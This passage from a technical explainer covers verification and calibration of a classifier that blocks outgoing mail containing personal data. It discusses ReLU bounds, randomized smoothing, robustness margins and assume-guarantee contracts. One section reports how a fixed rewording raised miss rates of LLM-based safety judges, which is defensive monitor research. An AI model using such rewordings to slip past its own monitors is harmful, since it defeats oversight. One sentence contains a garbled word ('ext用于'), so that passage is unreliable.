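A zonotope avoids the problem by keeping track of the variables each quantity depends on. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as all the points reached by starting at a centre and moving along several directions, each by any amount from −1 to 1. Here *a* = 0.5 + 0.15*u* and *b* = 0.2 + 0.15*v*, where *u* and *v* lie between −1 and 1. Then 2*a* − *b* is never negative, and the score is 0.9 + 0.3*u* − 0.075*v*. Both uses of *b* share the same *v*, so the minimum score is exactly 0.525.

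The verifier approximates a ReLU when its input *z* could be negative or positive. If *z* lies between −1 and 3, for example, the verifier can replace the ReLU's graph with the region between two straight lines, such as 0 below and ¾(*z* + 1) above. The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1, and good tools search for the slope that gives the best final bound.

If the bound is still too loose, branch and bound splits the problem into cases, discards those it can prove safe and splits the others again. In the example above, interval propagation succeeds if the verifier keeps halving the range of *b*:

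| Range of *b* | Lowest score by intervals | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.35 | 0.375 | Split |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.525 | Proved |
| 0.2 to 0.35 | 0.45 | Split |
| 0.2 to 0.275 | 0.525 | Proved |
| 0.275 to 0.35 | 0.488 | Split |
| 0.275 to 0.3125 | 0.525 | Proved |
| 0.3125 to 0.35 | 0.506 | Proved |

A verifier can also split on a ReLU, with one case for negative *z* and one for positive *z*. The ReLU is linear in each case, but splitting on 50 ReLUs could produce 2⁵⁰ cases. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Tools for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, and sometimes return "unknown".

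### What verifiers can handle

Developers compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds like those above with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems by proving the property or finding a counterexample. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

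| Network | Parameters | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | About 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGGNet16 problems allow changes to only a single pixel. The transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) have only two or three layers, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The benchmark's designers also removed the easiest transformer problems.

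The safeNLP benchmark is the closest to the mail gateway. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. One version of the network recognises people asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical queries. The designers generated variants of each sentence by changing characters and words and by having a language model reword it. They then took the smallest box that contained the variants' lists. The property to verify is that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

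The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A proof doesn't cover a rewording whose numbers fall outside the box. It also covers only the last few thousand parameters, with the large language model in front of them taken as given.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the analysis to whole language models, BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million), under very small changes to the word embeddings. Raising the method's safety multiplier from 1.5 to 2 left no unsound results in 450 checks on 150 samples, but lowered the share of certified cases at one setting from 54 to 40 per cent. This choice of multiplier is supported by testing, not by a proof. Even if the samples were independent, finding no failures in 150 would be compatible with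 a failure rate of about 2 per cent.

### Putting the network into a model checker

The models of repeated requests represented the classifier only by its miss rate. Putting the network itself into the model would let the model checker compute the score in every state. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, tried this with networks that choose actions in simple planning tasks, such as stacking blocks that may fall at random. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons.

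They encoded each network directly in the input languages of five general probabilistic model checkers, including PRISM and Storm. For the three tools that don't allow real-valued variables, they had to round the neurons' values. With limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory, the tools failed on every problem but one, which Storm solved in three minutes.

Vinzent and colleagues also developed a specialised method that groups states by whether they satisfy a few simple conditions, calculates the risk for the groups, and adds conditions when a counterexample is impossible in the real system. It finished on 16 of 32 problems. On one problem, whose network had 64 neurons per layer, it took about two hours to show that the risk was between 17 and 19 per cent. A document classifier is far larger than these networks, so a measured miss rate or an interval is still the practical choice for the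 gateway.

### Bugs and rounding errors

A bug in a verifier can make it "prove" something false. Such errors are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to most difficult problems. *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides networks trained to contain counterexamples that ordinary searches don't find, so a verifier that reports a proof for one of these networks must be wrong. The benchmark revealed bugs in three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN.

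In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools received penalties. Ladner and colleagues count wrong answers together with missing counterexamples, so the totals don't show how many proofs were false. The winner had one penalty. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, of which 86 were on the safeNLP text classifiers. Agate had 955, and its developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

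The scoring can also miss errors. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the winner reported 123. No other tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the benchmark's designers had filtered out most images with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

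Even a correct proof may describe a slightly different network from the one in use. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that verifiers bound the result of exact arithmetic, while deployed networks round at every step. The rounding depends on the precision and the order of operations, which can vary between machines and even between runs. They built networks that detect these differences and change their behaviour, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A network is unlikely to do this unless it was designed to, so a company could guard against ordinary rounding by requiring the proved score to clear the threshold by a small margin. That margin would not be enough if the company didn't trust the classifier's supplier.

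### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a similar guarantee without analyzing the network's internals, so it works for models of any size. It runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this "smoothed" classifier, not to the original one.

For inputs made of numbers, the usual alteration is to add normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ* to each number. If the classifier flags the noisy copies with probability *p* > ½, the smoothed answer can't change within a distance of

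*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

from the original input. Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is about 0.32.

The formula follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Moving the input by a distance *r* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. Among classifiers that flag a share *p* of the original cloud, the flagged share falls most for one that flags exactly the points on one side of a flat boundary, when the cloud moves directly towards the other side. The share after the move is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/*σ*), which stays above ½ as long as *r* is less than *R*.

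The company can only estimate *p* from samples, so the certificate holds with limited statistical confidence. If the classifier flags all of 1,000 noisy copies, the company can be 99.9 per cent confident that *p* is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. If it flags all of 10,000 copies, the radius is 0.80, so ten times as much computation increases the radius by only about 30 per cent. Each certificate has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, so 1,000 certified documents could include one false certificate on average.

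Smoothing needs a different kind of noise for text because words aren't numbers. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words and replaces them with similar ones. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes words at random and certifies the answer against a limited number of insertions, deletions and replacements.

Suppose a sender replaces *r* words and the smoothing deletes words at a fixed rate *ψ*. With probability *ψ*ʳ, it deletes all *r* replacements, leaving the same text as if the sender had changed nothing. The probability of flagging a copy can therefore fall by at most 1 − *ψ*ʳ. If the classifier flags 99 per cent of copies at a deletion rate of 90 per cent, it still flags more than half of them after up to six replacements, because 0.99 − (1 − 0.9⁶) is about 0.52. The same limit of six holds for insertions, deletions and mixtures of the three.

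But a 90 per cent deletion rate leaves the classifier with a tenth of the text. That is enough to recognise a long customer list, but in an email with one sentence about a colleague's dialysis, the only word that matters will usually be deleted. The company would have to measure the smoothed classifier's miss rate separately, and it could be much higher than the original's.

Huang and colleagues vary the deletion rate with the length of the text, because longer texts tolerate more deletion. The median number of texts covered by their certificates is up to 30 orders of magnitude higher than with earlier methods. For a 200-word text with a vocabulary of 50,000, that increase could mean only about five more replacements, because each one multiplies the number of possible texts by up to ten million.

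### No specification for "personal data"

All these methods prove that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A verifier would certify a classifier that gives every document a score of 0.1, for any set of changes. If a classifier misses a document, a stability proof for that document shows only that the classifier also misses every variant the proof covers.

To prove the classifier correct, an engineer would need a formula that is true of exactly the documents that contain personal data. The company bought the classifier because nobody could write that formula. *BarrierSteer* (2026), a paper on steering language models away from unsafe text, similarly argues that a worst-case safety guarantee would require a perfect classifier.

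Stability isn't always desirable either. If the sender deletes the only name in a short mail, the personal data is gone and the gateway should let the mail through. But a classifier certified against any six edits has to keep blocking it. The certificate should cover only changes that leave the personal data in place, but defining those changes again requires the missing specification.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to replace the missing specification with examples. They trained three toxicity classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and ran 10,000 harmful texts through them. For each text they recorded the list of numbers that the network passes to its final layer. They then drew boxes around these lists, each box giving a range for every number. The final layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into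 a score, so the lowest score in a box is easy to calculate exactly by taking whichever end of each range gives the smaller product.

For all three classifiers, every choice of boxes contained a point that the classifier scored as harmless. This held even when the threshold was low enough to catch every harmful text in the evaluation set. Kezins and colleagues conclude that none of the classifiers gives a strict guarantee over the region of harmful behaviour.

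That conclusion is correct for the boxes, but it doesn't show that a harmful text gets past the classifier. A box with hundreds or thousands of dimensions has corners far from any of the examples, and the researchers could not turn their counterexamples back into text. The boxes also leave out many harmful texts. The single box for the Llama classifier contained only 23 per cent of the harmful texts held back for testing, so even if the classifier had passed, the proof would not have applied to the other 77 per cent.

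The researchers also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the same points to get a probability instead of a yes-or-no result. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, certified coverage was 90 per cent for GPT-2, 80 per cent for Llama and 55 per cent for BERT. These figures depend on how well the fitted distributions describe harmful texts, so they don't bound what an attacker can do.

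### The robustness margin

A company doesn't need a definition of personal data if people label a sample of documents and the guarantee covers limited changes to documents of that kind. Ray works out how such changes affect a calibrated gate. The attacker knows the classifier and the threshold, and may alter the classifier's input within a budget *ρ*, for example by adding at most *ρ* words to a tool's output. The alterations don't affect the proposed action or whether it violates the policy. In the mail gateway, the document is what the sender wants to send, so the budget could cover only edits that leave the personal data in place.

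The robustness margin is the most that these alterations can raise the miss rate. It can differ between thresholds, and since calibration chooses the threshold from data, Ray uses the largest margin over all thresholds, written *η*. Suppose the company has calibrated on ordinary violations so that the risk of a leak over *H* decisions is at most *δ*. Under attack, the risk is at most

*δ* + *H* × *η*,

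or 1 if the sum is larger. The proof adds *η* to the miss rate of each decision and then applies the union bound. As with the original guarantee, the result is an average over calibration samples.

The margin has to be very small for the bound to be useful. With a 5 per cent limit over 20 decisions, a margin of 0.1 percentage points raises the bound to 7 per cent, a margin of 1 point raises it to 25 per cent, and a margin of 4.75 points raises it to 100 per cent. When the rates are small, the actual risk can be close to the bound. If every request is a violation and the attacker achieves the full margin independently each time, the risk is 1 − (1 − *β* − *η*)ᴴ, where *β* is the ordinary miss rate.

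Ray also measured the effect of one fixed rewording, chosen in advance, on 11 of the judges from the AgentDojo comparison. At a threshold of 0.5, the miss rate rose by 0.20 to 0.60 for eight of them, or 7 to 21 more misses on the 35 violations tested. For the other three judges, the data were compatible with no change.

An experiment like this can only give a lower bound on the margin, since a different rewording might have a larger effect. The three judges that showed no clear change could also have large margins. Ray treats the result as evidence of a weakness at one threshold, not as an estimate of *η*.

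In the worst case, an attacker can give violating documents any score that harmless documents receive. Any threshold that lets harmless documents through then also lets some attacks through, so the only gate that stops every attack is one that blocks every document.

### Stricter calibration

If the margin has a proven upper limit, the company can allow for it in advance. Ray's fix is to calibrate each decision to a miss rate of *δ*/*H* − *η* instead of *δ*/*H*, which brings the risk under attack back to *δ*. For a single decision with a 5 per cent limit and a margin of at most 2 points, the target becomes 3 per cent. This reduces the misses tolerated among 400 calibration documents from 19 to 11, which lowers the threshold, so the gateway blocks more harmless mail.

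The margin must be much smaller for longer sessions. Over 20 decisions, the target is 0.25 per cent before any allowance for attacks, so the repair is possible only if the margin is below 0.25 points. With a margin of 0.1 points, the company would need at least 666 calibration documents instead of 399. If the true margins for Ray's eight judges are anywhere near the measured increases, the repair is impossible for them at targets like these.

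Verification can supply the upper limit on the miss rate under attack, because a stability proof covers every permitted change, not just the ones somebody tried. Suppose the classifier flags 380 of 400 labelled documents that contain personal data, and a verifier proves that 340 of them stay flagged under every change within the budget. The attacker can then get at most 60 of the 400 through, or 15 per cent, and the 95 per cent upper confidence bound is about 18 per cent. An "unknown" result counts as a possible miss, so an incomplete verifier makes the bound looser but still valid. The bound applies to one threshold, which the company has to fix before the test.

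The company could also calibrate on worst-case scores. For each calibration document, it would calculate a proven lower limit on the score over all changes within the attacker's budget, and then apply conformal risk control to these limits. An altered document can't score below its limit, so the average miss rate stays within the target whichever of these changes the attacker makes.

This can cause many false blocks. If the score is the share of copies flagged in the deletion method, with a deletion rate of 90 per cent and a budget of six edits, each worst-case score is about 0.47 below the ordinary one. Calibrating against the attacker would then lower an ordinary threshold of 0.6 to 0.13, and the gateway would block every harmless document for which the classifier flags more than 13 per cent of the copies.

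The guarantee still assumes that the attacker starts from a document like those in the calibration set and makes at most six edits. Neither the margin nor the worst-case scores apply to an attacker who writes a document from scratch.

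## Assume-guarantee contracts for a learned component

Every useful bound on P3 so far has combined an argument about the classifier with one about the rules, retries and lockouts around it. The first might be that the classifier misses at most 2.3 per cent of the documents with personal data. Assume-guarantee reasoning lets an engineer make the two arguments separately and combine them correctly using a contract, which states what a component assumes of its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. The engineer proves that the gateway is safe with any classifier that meets the contract, then shows that the installed classifier meets it. If the company changes the classifier, only the second step has to be repeated.

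### The probabilistic rule

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, gave a rule for systems that involve both chance and free choice. Let ⟨*A*⟩≥*p* mean that property *A* holds with probability at least *p*, whatever choices the surroundings make. For two components *M*₁ and *M*₂ and a requirement *G*, the rule is:

1. Show that *M*₁ satisfies ⟨*A*⟩≥*p* on its own.
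2. Show that if *M*₂ is part of any system in which *A* holds with probability at least *p*, then *G* holds with probability at least *q*.
3. Conclude that *M*₁ and *M*₂ together satisfy ⟨*G*⟩≥*q*.

In their example, *M*₁ is a controller that shuts down a device, *M*₂. The controller should send a warning before the shutdown signal, but it omits the warning with probability 0.2. The device always powers down correctly after a warning, and does so 90 per cent of the time without one. The contract requires *A*, "the warning comes before the shutdown", to hold with probability at least 0.8. In step 2, a program searches for a pattern of choices that meets this contract but makes the device fail with probability above 0.02. It finds none, because the device can fail in at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of cases. The whole system therefore works with probability at least 0.98.

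The search in step 2 is a linear program that uses the device and the short statement *A* but not the controller's internals, which is useful when *M*₁ is a classifier with billions of parameters. *Compositional Probabilistic Verification through Multi-Objective Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2013) added further rules and implemented the method as an extension of PRISM. Engineers originally had to write *A* by hand. *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning* (Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker) automated that step with a learning algorithm.

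The original rule needs exact probabilities inside each component. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) ext用于 it to probabilities that depend on unknown parameters, such as a miss rate *m* between 0 and 1 per cent. Both steps must then hold for every value in the same range. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) also covers interval models. The rules remain sound if the unknown probabilities can change at every step in response to what has happened so far. They don't carry over directly if each probability stays fixed, or if an engineer combines two components by multiplying their interval endpoints.

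### When the two proofs concern different documents

In Kwiatkowska and colleagues' rule, step 1 must hold for every choice the surroundings could make. If the surroundings choose the document, the classifier must meet the contract on every document separately, which nobody can show for personal data. A company therefore replaces "for every choice" with "on average over documents of this kind". The rule still works, provided both steps refer to the same documents.

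Suppose the company tests the classifier on violating documents from its archive of sent mail. Nine-tenths are payroll exports, which normally go to an approved payroll provider, and the classifier catches them all. The other tenth are informal messages to outsiders, and it misses 3 per cent of those, so its overall miss rate is 0.3 per cent. An engineer has proved that a miss rate of at most 0.33 per cent keeps the risk of a leak over three attempts within 1 per cent. Both results are correct, but together they don't show that the gateway is safe, because Rule A permits mail to approved recipients whatever the score. The classifier's answer therefore matters only for the informal messages, for which the risk over three independent attempts is 1 − 0.97³, or about 8.7 per cent.

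If the relevant documents make up a share *w* of those tested and the overall miss rate is *m*, the miss rate on the relevant documents can be as high as *m*/*w*. Here that is 0.3 per cent divided by 0.1, or 3 per cent. A contract for the gateway should therefore cover documents with personal data that owners with current access try to send to unapproved recipients, including what they send after a denial.

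### Replacing the network with its confusion matrix

Three papers from 2023 show different ways to find a contract for a neural network. All three study vehicles that use cameras, where the network estimates something about the world that the controller can't observe directly.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, examined an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet looks at a photograph and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The researchers took the camera and network out of the model. In their place they put a table of how often TaxiNet gives each estimate for each true position, measured on 11,108 labelled images. Such a table is called a confusion matrix. For the heading, it is:

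| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The resulting Markov chain is small enough for PRISM, which took less than a tenth of a second to calculate the probability of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps. The size of the chain depends on the number of possible estimates, not on the size of the network. The earlier models of the mail gateway used the same idea, with a miss rate and a false-block rate in place of this table.

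The researchers also tested a guard that checks the network's internal values for patterns associated with large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another photograph, and it stops the aircraft after too many failures in a row. About 82 per cent of the images passed. The heading estimate was right for 76 per cent of those, compared with 70 per cent of all images. The calculated risk of an accident also fell. A gateway could similarly send doubtful documents to a person.

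Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent draws from a distribution that never changes, and they describe relaxing this assumption as important future work. The chain also draws a new estimate at every step, independently of the last one. Consecutive photographs of the same taxiway in the same light may well produce the same error, just as a resent document may be missed again. The table is itself an estimate. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for the final result, but only up to four steps because the calculation took so long. The intervals also leave out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, none of the 2,101 images with a left heading produced the estimate "right", but that is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.14 per cent.

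### Deriving the weakest assumption

An engineer can also start from the safety requirement and work out what the network has to do, without measuring the network first. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), applies this to the same aircraft. It computes the weakest assumption, a condition that a network satisfies if and only if it keeps the aircraft safe.

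The algorithm first lets the network give any estimate at any time and marks the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far. It then works backwards, marking every state from which the aircraft's own movement leads inevitably to a marked one. The resulting assumption lists the estimates that the network must not give in each situation. With three possible distances and three headings, the model of the aircraft and controller has 99 states and the monitor built from the assumption has 7. With 101 distances, the model has 92,709 states and the monitor has 301, and the calculation takes 82 seconds.

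The weakest assumption can be much easier to meet than requiring the network to be always correct. For example, if the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing right, three of the nine possible estimates are safe. Each of them makes the controller turn left, so a network that confuses them with one another does no harm.

For the mail gateway, the weakest assumption that guarantees P3 is

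( ¬*r* ∧ ¬*a* ∧ *o* ∧ *d* ) → *s* ≥ 0.5.

The classifier has to flag personal data when an owner with current access writes to an unapproved recipient. In every other case it may return anything. This assumption is weaker than *d* → *s* ≥ 0.5, the earlier one that made P3 provable. It also determines which documents belong in the test set.

The gateway can't check this assumption while it runs, because it has no access to *d*. Păsăreanu and colleagues couldn't observe the aircraft's true position at run time either, so they also derived an assumption about the estimates alone. It is stricter, and for some systems no sequence of estimates satisfies it. It works for the aircraft because the starting position is known and each command moves the aircraft predictably, so a monitor can track the true position. However, the probability that the network would violate this stricter assumption approached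 1 on longer runs. The gateway can't use a similar method, because one document's contents can't be worked out from the previous document's score. The only assumption about scores alone that guarantees P3 is that every document an owner sends to an unapproved recipient scores at least 0.5, which means the gateway would block all such documents.

### Dividing one contract by another

A contract can also contain numbers, and finding the contract for a missing part is then like division. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that takes a contract for the whole system and a contract for one part, and calculates a contract for the missing part that is sufficient for the whole system to meet its contract.

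One of their examples is a car approaching a crosswalk. The requirement for the whole car is that it behaves safely towards a pedestrian with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1*d*), where *d* is the distance, from 1 to 10 (this *d* has nothing to do with personal data). The controller's contract is that if the detector recognises pedestrians at a rate *t* of at least 0.6, the car is safe with probability at least 1.58*t* − 0.622. The car meets the requirement if

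1.58*t* − 0.622 ≥ 0.99(1 − 0.1*d*),

which gives *t* ≥ 1.02 − 0.063*d*. The detector must therefore recognise about 96 per cent of pedestrians at distance 1 and about 71 per cent at distance 5. Beyond about 6.7, the controller's own minimum of 60 per cent applies.

The people who build the detector can use these figures as targets. But the controller's contract is a linear lower bound on probabilities that the researchers calculated for a sample of detection rates, so they established it only for the range they sampled. The division is exact, but its result is no more reliable than the two contracts it uses.

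### Working backwards from a session limit

The company can use the same method to decide how much testing its classifier needs. In the Markov chain with a lockout after three denials, the risk of a leak stays within 1 per cent only if the miss rate is at most about 0.33 per cent. The *δ*/*H* split gives almost the same limit, a third of a per cent, without assuming that misses are independent, and this limit becomes the classifier's contract.

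By the zero-failure formula, showing this with 95 per cent confidence requires testing the classifier on 898 violating documents without a miss. A test that allows one or two misses needs more documents, but a good classifier is more likely to pass it. The last column below shows how often a classifier with a true miss rate of 0.1 per cent, less than a third of the permitted rate, would pass.

| Misses allowed | Violating documents needed | Chance that the good classifier passes |
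|---|---|---|
| 0 | 898 | 41% |
| 1 | 1,422 | 58% |
| 2 | 1,887 | 71% |

The company has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it planned for 898 documents, found one miss and then continued to 1,422, it would be giving the classifier two chances to pass. The existing test, with 4 misses in 400, falls far short of the requirement in every row.

The limit applies to all three attempts, so the test documents must include messages that senders have reworded after a denial. The company could allow a lower miss rate on first attempts and a higher one on later attempts, as long as the three rates add up to 1 per cent, but it would then need a separate test for each. If senders may deliberately alter documents to fool the classifier, each allowed rate must also cover the robustness margin.

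### Moving to a new environment

A contract tested in one place may not hold in another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, deal with this by nesting one probability inside another. Their method has three steps:

1. Measure the vision system in the original environment and build an interval model that contains its true error rates with confidence 1 − *α*.
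2. Use a model checker to show that every system within those intervals is safe with probability at least 1 − *β*.
3. Collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability, 1 − *γ*, that its error rates also lie within the intervals.

The final guarantee is that, with probability 1 − *γ*, the system in the new environment is safe with probability at least 1 − *β*. Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated route-following task and on a benchmark in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. It reliably distinguished environments like the original from changed ones.

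Suppose the mail company opens a foreign office and tests the classifier on 300 violating documents from there, and it misses none. Step 3 is Bayesian, so it needs a starting belief about the miss rate. If the company treats all miss rates as equally likely, there is a 63 per cent probability that the new office's miss rate is within the contract of 0.33 per cent, which keeps the session risk within 1 per cent. There is a 95 per cent probability that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, but this only keeps the session risk within 3 per cent. The stronger guarantee is therefore less likely to apply. A different starting belief would change both probabilities.

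### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies, for each true state of the world, a set of outputs that the network may give. *Refining Perception Contracts* by Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) requires the contract to meet two conditions. Conformance means that the network's outputs always fall within the set. Correctness means that the system stays safe whichever outputs from the set the network gives. If the contract meets both conditions in every state the system can reach, the system is safe.

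The paper proves correctness mathematically but can only measure conformance. It bounds the measurement error with Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for any rate but very loose for rare errors. For 898 documents without a miss, the inequality gives an upper bound of 4.1 per cent on the miss rate, while the Clopper-Pearson method gives 0.33 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality also requires the contract to be chosen before the data arrive, but the paper's algorithm fits the contract to the same data.

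The algorithm can also search for the conditions under which the system is provably safe and remove the rest from the contract, which is more useful for the gateway. For an automated landing system, it can identify problem conditions such as a low sun. A mail company could limit its contract in the same way, such as to English text documents of up to 20 pages. The gateway can check these conditions itself and refuse anything else, so they become part of the policy and no one has to trust that they hold.

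Conformance is hard to monitor in operation because nobody has the true state to compare with. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) instead describes a method that takes the network's output and estimates the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of those states were the real one. In simulated cruise control in rain and fog, the correction kept 33 of 45 scenarios safe where the original system had become unsafe, and journeys in the corrected scenarios took 2.8 per cent longer on average. The paper attributes the 12 failures to estimated sets that left out the true state. The method learns these sets from data, so it gives no strict guarantee.

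In the mail gateway, the state is whether the document contains personal data. A score of 0.3 could come from either kind of document, so the cautious response is to block it. The method then amounts to lowering the threshold until almost no document with personal data scores below it, which again reduces missed violations at the expense of more false blocks.

### Assumptions that papers leave out

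A guarantee about a model applies to a real system only if the assumptions that connect them are true. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed how well researchers state those assumptions. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and run-time safety of physical systems.

Just over half of the labels assigned to assumptions in the reviewed papers concerned the mathematical model, and only 8.5 per cent concerned sensing and perception. The papers rarely stated assumptions about neural networks explicitly, even when their systems contained one, and usually treated the network as another mathematical function. When a guarantee for such a system fails, it is hard to tell whether the network was responsible. Safety was the most common guarantee, but papers with safety guarantees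 seldom stated how reliable perception had to be.

The survey excluded security research, so its results don't cover access-control papers. But the omission it found would be easy to repeat for the gateway. A report that P3 holds "assuming a correct classifier" leaves out the miss rate, the documents that rate applies to, the classifier's version and the number of attempts.

### Checking the contract after deployment

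Some of these assumptions are easy to check while the gateway runs.

| Assumption | Check | What the check can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier is the tested version | Compare version identifiers | A supplier's unannounced change |
| The document is of a tested type | Check format, length and language | New wording in a familiar format |
| Senders get three attempts | Count denials | Colleagues who share a document |
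| Current mail resembles the test documents | Compare scores and other features | A change in the few violating documents |
| The miss rate is at most 0.33% | Label a sample of documents | Misses outside the sample |

Version pinning means that the gateway uses only the version the company tested, including the threshold and the software that extracts text from attachments. The request's context can include the version identifier, and rule B can require the tested version as an ordinary condition. The solver can then prove that a score from any other version never permits a send. After an unplanned update, rule B would permit nothing, but mail to approved recipients would continue. If an outside supplier runs the classifier, the company can also submit a fixed set of documents every day and look for changes in the scores. For a stochastic classifier, it has to compare the spread of scores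 over many runs, because single scores vary even when the classifier hasn't changed.

A drift test compares current mail with the test documents, for example by the share of scores in each band. It can quickly detect a new file format or language, but it is much less sensitive to changes in documents that contain personal data. If 1 per cent of requests contain personal data and all of them move from a high score to a low one, the share in any band changes by at most one percentage point, which ordinary weekly variation could easily hide. The test can also raise a false alarm, because a change in harmless mail can trigger it without affecting the miss rate.

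The company has to keep labelling documents to check the miss rate itself. An ordinary 95 per cent bound is valid for a single check, and each weekly recalculation adds another chance of error. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that are all correct together with 95 per cent confidence, however often the company checks and whenever it stops.

One way to build such a sequence is to test every possible miss rate separately. After each document, the company calculates the probability of the results so far under that rate, and the average of this probability over all rates. It rules the rate out once the average is 20 times higher. The probability of ever ruling out the true rate is at most 1 in 20. If the average gives all rates equal weight, it takes about 3,330 violating documents without a miss to rule out every rate above 0.33 per cent, compared with 898 for a single test. Giving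 more weight to low rates can reduce this to below 1,500.

This calculation assumes a constant miss rate. If the rate rises after a year of good results, the old results can hide the increase for a long time. The company should therefore begin a new sequence after each update and at regular intervals.

### Why misses are hard to see

People complain about false blocks because their mail doesn't arrive. When the classifier misses a message it should have blocked, the message arrives and the sender may not know that anything went wrong. So a fall in complaints could mean that the classifier has improved or that it has stopped catching anything.

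Auditing the mail that the gateway lets through would not by itself establish the contract's miss rate. Suppose people read 1,000 randomly chosen mails that the gateway sent to unapproved recipients and find no personal data. Then, with 95 per cent confidence, at most about 0.3 per cent of such mails contain any. That figure is a share of the allowed mail, whereas the contract's 0.33 per cent is a share of the violating requests.

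The difference is large when violations are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 requests to send mail to unapproved recipients contain personal data, and the gateway misses 300 of them. If it lets through all the harmless mail, personal data appears in 300 of the 99,300 allowed mails, about 0.3 per cent. The clean audit is therefore compatible with a miss rate of about 30 per cent, roughly 90 times what the contract permits. To confirm the contract this way, people would have to read about 89,000 allowed mails without finding a violation. They would have to read about as many unfiltered requests to collect 898 violating documents.

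The company can make an audit more efficient by reading more of the mail that scored just below the threshold. If that band holds 5 per cent of the allowed mail and 80 per cent of the misses, readers find misses there 16 times as often as in a random sample. They still have to read some mail from every band, because a classifier can give misses very low scores, and then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

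The company can also send documents with invented personal data through the gateway and count how many get past. This measures a miss rate directly, and 898 such documents without a miss would meet the numerical target. But the result applies only to documents like the ones the testers wrote. To check whether real violations resemble those documents, the company again needs examples of real violations, including some the classifier missed.

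## How to state the guarantee

A company that has proved and measured all this might still describe the result as "The gateway is verified never to leak personal data."

"Never" is false, because the company's test found 4 misses in 400 documents. "Verified" applies only to the rules. The solver proved that the gateway sends nothing to an unapproved recipient unless the score is below 0.5 (P3′), but nobody proved that the classifier's score is right. "Leak" covers more than P3 does, since rule A lets staff send personal data to approved recipients, who may pass it on. "Personal data" means, in practice, whatever the people who labelled the test documents took it to mean. The sentence also leaves out P1 and P2, which the company has proved.

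Suppliers use similar wording. AWS lists "strong guarantees" among the benefits of its gateway's policies, and an AWS announcement promises "consistent enforcement" when those policies use classifier results. In Jinno's trial, however, the gateway blocked the same sentence only three times out of four.

### The claim rewritten

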